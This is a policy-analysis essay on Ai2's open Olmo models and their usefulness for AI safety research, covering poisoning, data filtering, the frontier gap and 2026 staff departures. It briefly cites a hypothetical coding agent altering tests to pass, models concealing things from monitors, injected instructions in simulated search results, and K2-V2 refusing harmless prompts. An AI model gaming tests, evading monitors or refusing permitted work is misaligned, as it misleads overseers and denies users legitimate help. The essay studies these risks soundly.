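**Poisoning.** An attacker could try to influence a future model by planting misleading text where the developer will collect it. Ai2's published data and filtering code show which sources it uses and what kind of text passes its filters, so an attacker targeting the next Olmo would have less to guess. But an attacker aiming at language models in general would learn little from Ai2, because most developers are already known to use Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub. Openness also helps with detection, because outsiders can search Dolma for suspicious text and, if they find any, test its effect by retraining a small model without it, which only the developer can do with a secret dataset.

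Code and checkpoints add less risk. The code is useful mainly to people who want to repeat or modify the training, so releasing it carries the same risks as releasing the recipe. A checkpoint from late in pretraining lets someone finish the training with different data at a fraction of the full cost. But someone who wanted a harmful model could get much the same result by training the published base model further, which is already possible with any open-weight developer's base model once it is released. Intermediate checkpoints are also weaker than the finished model. They are very valuable for research and of little use for attacks, so releasing them is probably the easiest part of Ai2's practice to defend.

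Ai2's safety datasets are a special case, because someone could use the jailbreaks in them to attack a chatbot. But these jailbreaks imitate tactics that people were already using in 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against them.

### Removing dangerous material before training

If people can undo refusals, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material. In 2024, NTIA mentioned that developers might weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it, but said that little was known about how well the available safeguards worked. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The idea is that further training can easily undo a model's refusals, but would have to teach the filtered material from scratch.

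Two studies described earlier indirectly support this idea. Rosser and Lee mostly failed to remove behaviors by filtering fine-tuning data, while Tice and colleagues had a more lasting effect by filtering pretraining data. Neither experiment was about dangerous knowledge, but both suggest that a developer who wants to keep something out of a model should start with pretraining.

Filtering has limits, however, because someone who has the removed documents can train the model on them or include them in a prompt. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model that works with DNA and proteins, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision not to give an open-weight model dangerous abilities is "far from final". Filtering can still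 be worthwhile if attackers then need expertise and hard-to-find data, since many would-be attackers have neither.

Filtering probably also works better against biological weapons than against hacking. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specialized facts that appear in relatively few documents, and a model is unlikely to work these out from general biology. Hacking depends much more on understanding how programs work, which a model also learns from ordinary code. A developer could not remove this understanding without making the model bad at programming.

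Ai2 is well placed to test such filtering, which it apparently did not apply to Olmo 3's web data. Ai2 or an outside group could filter Dolma, repeat the pretraining with everything else unchanged, and compare the two models. This would cost millions of dollars for a 32-billion-parameter model. The small Olmicro models are far cheaper to train, but they may do so poorly on questions about pathogens or weapons, even without the filter, that it would make no measurable difference. A 7-billion-parameter model would be a reasonable compromise.

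If Ai2 adopted such a filter for its own releases, it would have to publish less. It currently releases both a large pool of cleaned text and the selection it used for training. If it filtered only the selection, anyone could compare the two and find the documents it had considered dangerous, already sorted from trillions of tokens of harmless text. It would need to remove them from the pool as well, and perhaps keep the filter private, since someone could run it on Common Crawl to collect the same material. Outsiders would then have to trust Ai2's account of what it had removed. That seems acceptable for a small, well-defined set of documents, and researchers who needed to check the filter could do so under an agreement.

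## The gap to frontier models and Ai2's losses of 2026

Olmo adds little risk because anyone can download stronger models, but its relative weakness may also make it a poor guide to how stronger models behave. Ai2's argument for openness depends on two conditions, neither of which was secure by the end of 2026. Olmo must resemble the models people worry about closely enough for findings about it to apply to them, and someone must keep making new versions as those models change.

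### How far behind Olmo is

Olmo's newest reasoning and chat models date from December 2025. They were behind the best closed models then, so they are now more than a year behind, while the strongest open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. Nathan Lambert, who organized the Tülu 3 project and worked on Olmo until 2026, concedes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Ai2's work was far from the frontier in performance, even among models of similar size. For example, the older Qwen 3 32B beat Olmo 3.1 Think 32B on WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge.

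Olmo is also small, though counting weights exaggerates the difference. Olmo 3 32B uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The open project Marin is training a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, but only 23 billion weights are active for each token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations for Olmo 3 32B and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Marin's model. Marin's model therefore needs a little over twice the computation, though it has nearly 17 times as many weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish these figures for their models.

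The gap in post-training is probably more important. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University (Lambert, 2026), cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. Pretraining's estimated share fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

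Ai2 does the reverse. Ettinger and colleagues report that its extra reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 chips. That is about 4,700 chip-days, only 8% of what the model's original training took. The contrast would remain even if the SemiAnalysis estimates were well off.

The training tasks also differ. Lambert's talk includes figures from Microsoft AI on a million task attempts made during one day of reinforcement learning. The median attempt at a software engineering problem lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning consists mainly of mathematics, code and chat prompts that the model answers in a single turn. If long, repeated attempts at difficult tasks teach a model to cheat or to hide its mistakes, researchers won't find the cause in Olmo 3's data.

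### Lambert's view of open post-training

When he left Ai2, Lambert wrote that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He attributed this to how quickly other laboratories, open and closed, were improving their models with new methods. One of these is on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from how a stronger model would have continued them. Some developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, such as coding, then use this method to combine the specialists into one model. Olmo 3 still uses SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence.

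This affects the best safety evidence from Olmo, because much of it concerns DPO. A company that no longer relies on preference pairs has less use for the finding that they can teach a model to comply with harmful requests. The finding isn't obsolete, because developers train the specialists with older-style recipes, according to Lambert's slides, and a harmful habit in a specialist could presumably pass to the combined model. Nobody has tested whether this happens with Olmo.

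People working on Marin describe similar obstacles. Feuer (2026) writes in *Post-Training in the Open* that open software for reinforcement learning is immature and that there is very little good public data for it. Some other new laboratories buy private datasets from brokers, but a fully open project could not publish that data. Feuer estimates that Marin's latest finished model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

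Lambert nevertheless defends Ai2's best work as research infrastructure. A public recipe lets outsiders ask specific questions about training, and Ai2 could never answer all the interesting ones itself. On a visit to a leading university, he heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026), a set of slides by an Ai2 researcher, lists some of the uses, including tracing behavior to pretraining data and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge. Researchers can do this work without the strongest model, but they need files that the developers of the strongest models keep private.

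This is a good defense of Olmo as a scientific instrument, but a weaker defense of the claim that safety research as a whole needs models like it, because an instrument suits only some questions. Lambert also has a stake in the argument. He now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research, and he told his Cornell audience that the gap can be closed with a lot of funding and commitment.

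### Which safety questions Olmo can help answer

Olmo is well suited to studying how training changes an ordinary assistant. Researchers can find out which data made it comply with harmful requests, when in training it began giving in to users, and whether a test's prompts were in its training data. The 7B and 32B models already refuse requests, flatter users and memorize text, so seeing how they were trained helps more than a stronger model would. Olmo is also suited to studying character training, which is how developers create a model's personality. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) lists the effects of character training on safety and trust among the questions that researchers have badly neglected.

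Other questions depend on abilities that Olmo may not have. A test of how much a model helps someone break into a network is informative about frontier models only if the model is about as good at hacking as they are. Studies of deception have the same problem. If Olmo behaved identically in tests and in real use, it might be because it can't tell them apart, whereas a stronger model might be able to. A monitor that catches a 7B model's clumsy attempts to conceal something could also miss a more skilled attempt.

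Some failures also take time to develop. A coding agent might work honestly for an hour, fail repeatedly, and then alter the tests so that its program passes. A model that loses track of the task after a few steps doesn't work long enough to show this kind of failure.

Ai2 has begun to publish material for studying agents. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026) describes a fully open research agent with 4 billion weights that Ai2 trained entirely in simulated search environments. Safety researchers could hide malicious instructions in the simulated search results, retrain the agent on such cases, and see whether it learns to ignore them. Simulation would let them hold the search results constant, which they could not do on the live web. But such a small agent that mainly searches is a limited stand-in for one that can change files on a company's servers.

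Smaller models matter too. Lambert expects medium-sized open models trained for particular tasks to complement frontier models because they cost much less to run. Olmo is already a close match for someone deploying a 7B or 32B assistant.

### Do findings carry over to larger models?

Several safety findings do hold across the model sizes researchers have tested. DPO weakened resistance to jailbreaks in Ai2's Tülu models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The formatting instruction that led OLMo 2 7B to give harmful answers had a larger effect on the 32B model. Goodfire's remedy of removing the worst 5% of preference pairs also worked at every size tested. Compared with ordinary DPO, it reduced harmful answers by 56% in Olmo 3 7B, 64% in Olmo 3.1 32B and 75% in Tülu 3 70B.

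The reduction was only 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size as the smaller Olmo and was trained on the same preference data. The choice of base model can evidently matter more than a fourfold difference in size.

Average ability is fairly predictable. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. Open Athena has gone further by publishing, before the end of pretraining, a forecast of how Marin's 535B model will score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts text. An accurate forecast would make small models more useful for planning large training runs, but a model's skill at predicting text is weak evidence of whether it will deceive its users.

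Safety behavior is less regular. Toxicity in the Pythia models stopped rising beyond a certain size, so a trend fitted to the smallest models would have overestimated it in the largest. DPO barely changed how well Olmo 3 7B Instruct distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it made the 32B version much worse at this. The training stage that matters most can also differ between models. SFT and DPO largely determined which questions Olmo 3 7B gave in on, while reinforcement learning determined most of the pattern in OLMo 2 32B. The two models are from different generations, so size may not be the cause, but someone who studied only the 7B model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OLMo 2 32B.

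None of these comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion weights, or one whose developer spent most of its compute on reinforcement learning. They therefore provide little direct evidence about frontier models. A result on Olmo is best treated as a hypothesis that developers of larger models would have to test on those models.

Methods developed on Olmo probably carry over to frontier models more easily than measurements made on it. A frontier company could run Goodfire's probe procedure on its own preference data without assuming that its model behaves like Olmo. The researchers would have used Olmo to check that the method works. But outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of what it found.

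### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 told its staff that Ali Farhadi would step down as chief executive the next day. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that the two had discussed the change for about six months, which means the talks began before the release of Olmo 3. Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donors' money. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive for the second time.

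Later that month, GeekWire reported that Farhadi was joining Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Three colleagues went too: Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer; Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo; and Ranjay Krishna, who led the Molmo models for images and video.

By mid-May, GeekWire had identified at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including what it called the core of the Olmo effort. They included Dirk Groeneveld, first author of the original OLMo paper, and Pete Walsh and Luca Soldaini, the first two authors listed on OLMo 2. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures". Ten people are about 5% of a staff of 200, but probably few of their colleagues had as much experience training Olmo.

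Lambert had also left by early June. He writes in Interconnects that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3, though he credits colleagues with great work that spring. His departure and Hajishirzi's are a particular loss for safety research, which has relied heavily on Ai2's post-training data and models.

Funding was part of the reason for the departures, according to people who spoke to GeekWire anonymously. They expected that once the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology began funding Ai2 through proposals, it would favor practical applications over open foundation models. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy. All of Ai2's 2026 programs were already fully funded, so any effect of the funding change on model development would mostly appear from 2027.

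Ai2's output since then is consistent with a move towards applications, but doesn't prove one. Of nine announcements that Ai2 listed from August to November, three were mainly about language models. The other six were about robots, climate, satellite images and tools for scientists. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the climate project has about $5 million from Google, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. Ai2 plans to release the training code, so applied work can still be open, but it won't help anyone study why a chatbot complies with a harmful request.

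### Will there be another large Olmo?

Ai2's best protection against these losses is its five-year, $152 million project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. The project's new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips came online in May 2026. Noah Smith, who leads the project, stayed at Ai2, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned as its research lead. Ai2 quotes Beltagy on plans for new architectures, multimodal models, "scaled pretraining" and reinforcement learning.

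The project's budget averages about $30 million a year. Ai2 put the chip cost of training Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million and says that in some cases 82% of the compute in a training effort goes to exploratory work. If that held for Olmo 3 and the $2.75 million covered the remaining 18%, compute for the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. Ai2 could afford another model of that size, even with staff and other research to pay for, but it could not compete with companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

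Ai2 has said that the successor to Olmo 3 was in pretraining in October 2026, which normally means training from scratch, but it gave no size or release date. A week earlier, Wiggers (2026) had announced new training software for mixture-of-experts models in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*. The software is designed to scale into the trillion-parameter range, and Wiggers called it one of the core systems behind the next Olmo. That makes a larger model plausible, but it does not commit Ai2 to training one. Ai2 has also not committed to further large models after this successor.

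The releases of late 2026 show that Ai2 can still train and document models. Olmicro came out on November 30, and Molmo 3, which can reason about three-dimensional scenes, followed on December 3 with its weights, data and code (Wiggers, 2026, *Molmo 3*). But neither Olmicro nor Olmo Hybrid has a complete chain of post-trained models. Until Ai2 releases the next Olmo, it will remain unclear whether it can still produce such a chain with safety data at each step.

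The existing models will stay useful for some time, whatever happens at Ai2. Researchers still use Pythia, from 2023, although its largest model does no better than chance on MMLU. The Olmo 3 recipe can also remain usable after the people who wrote it have left. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) repeated pretraining and midtraining on Google's chips and matched Ai2's results on held-out tests. However, the paper lists Ai2's team as co-authors, so it does not show whether the documents are sufficient on their own, and the work did not cover post-training.

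If Ai2 stopped, Marin would be the most obvious successor. Its 535B run was due to finish pretraining on December 1, 2026, and the project shares its code, experiments and logs during training. The Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2 also come with their data, and both have versions with 70 billion weights, more than twice as many as the largest Olmo. These groups could probably continue fully open pretraining without Ai2. Post-training would be harder, since Marin took it up seriously only in 2026, and K2-V2 refused nearly all of the harmless prompts that Ai2 had worded like jailbreaks. All of them could start from the safety data Ai2 has already published. Marin would still have ties to one of Ai2's backers, since the chips for its largest run are a gift from the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Nvidia provides about half the money for Ai2's main project.
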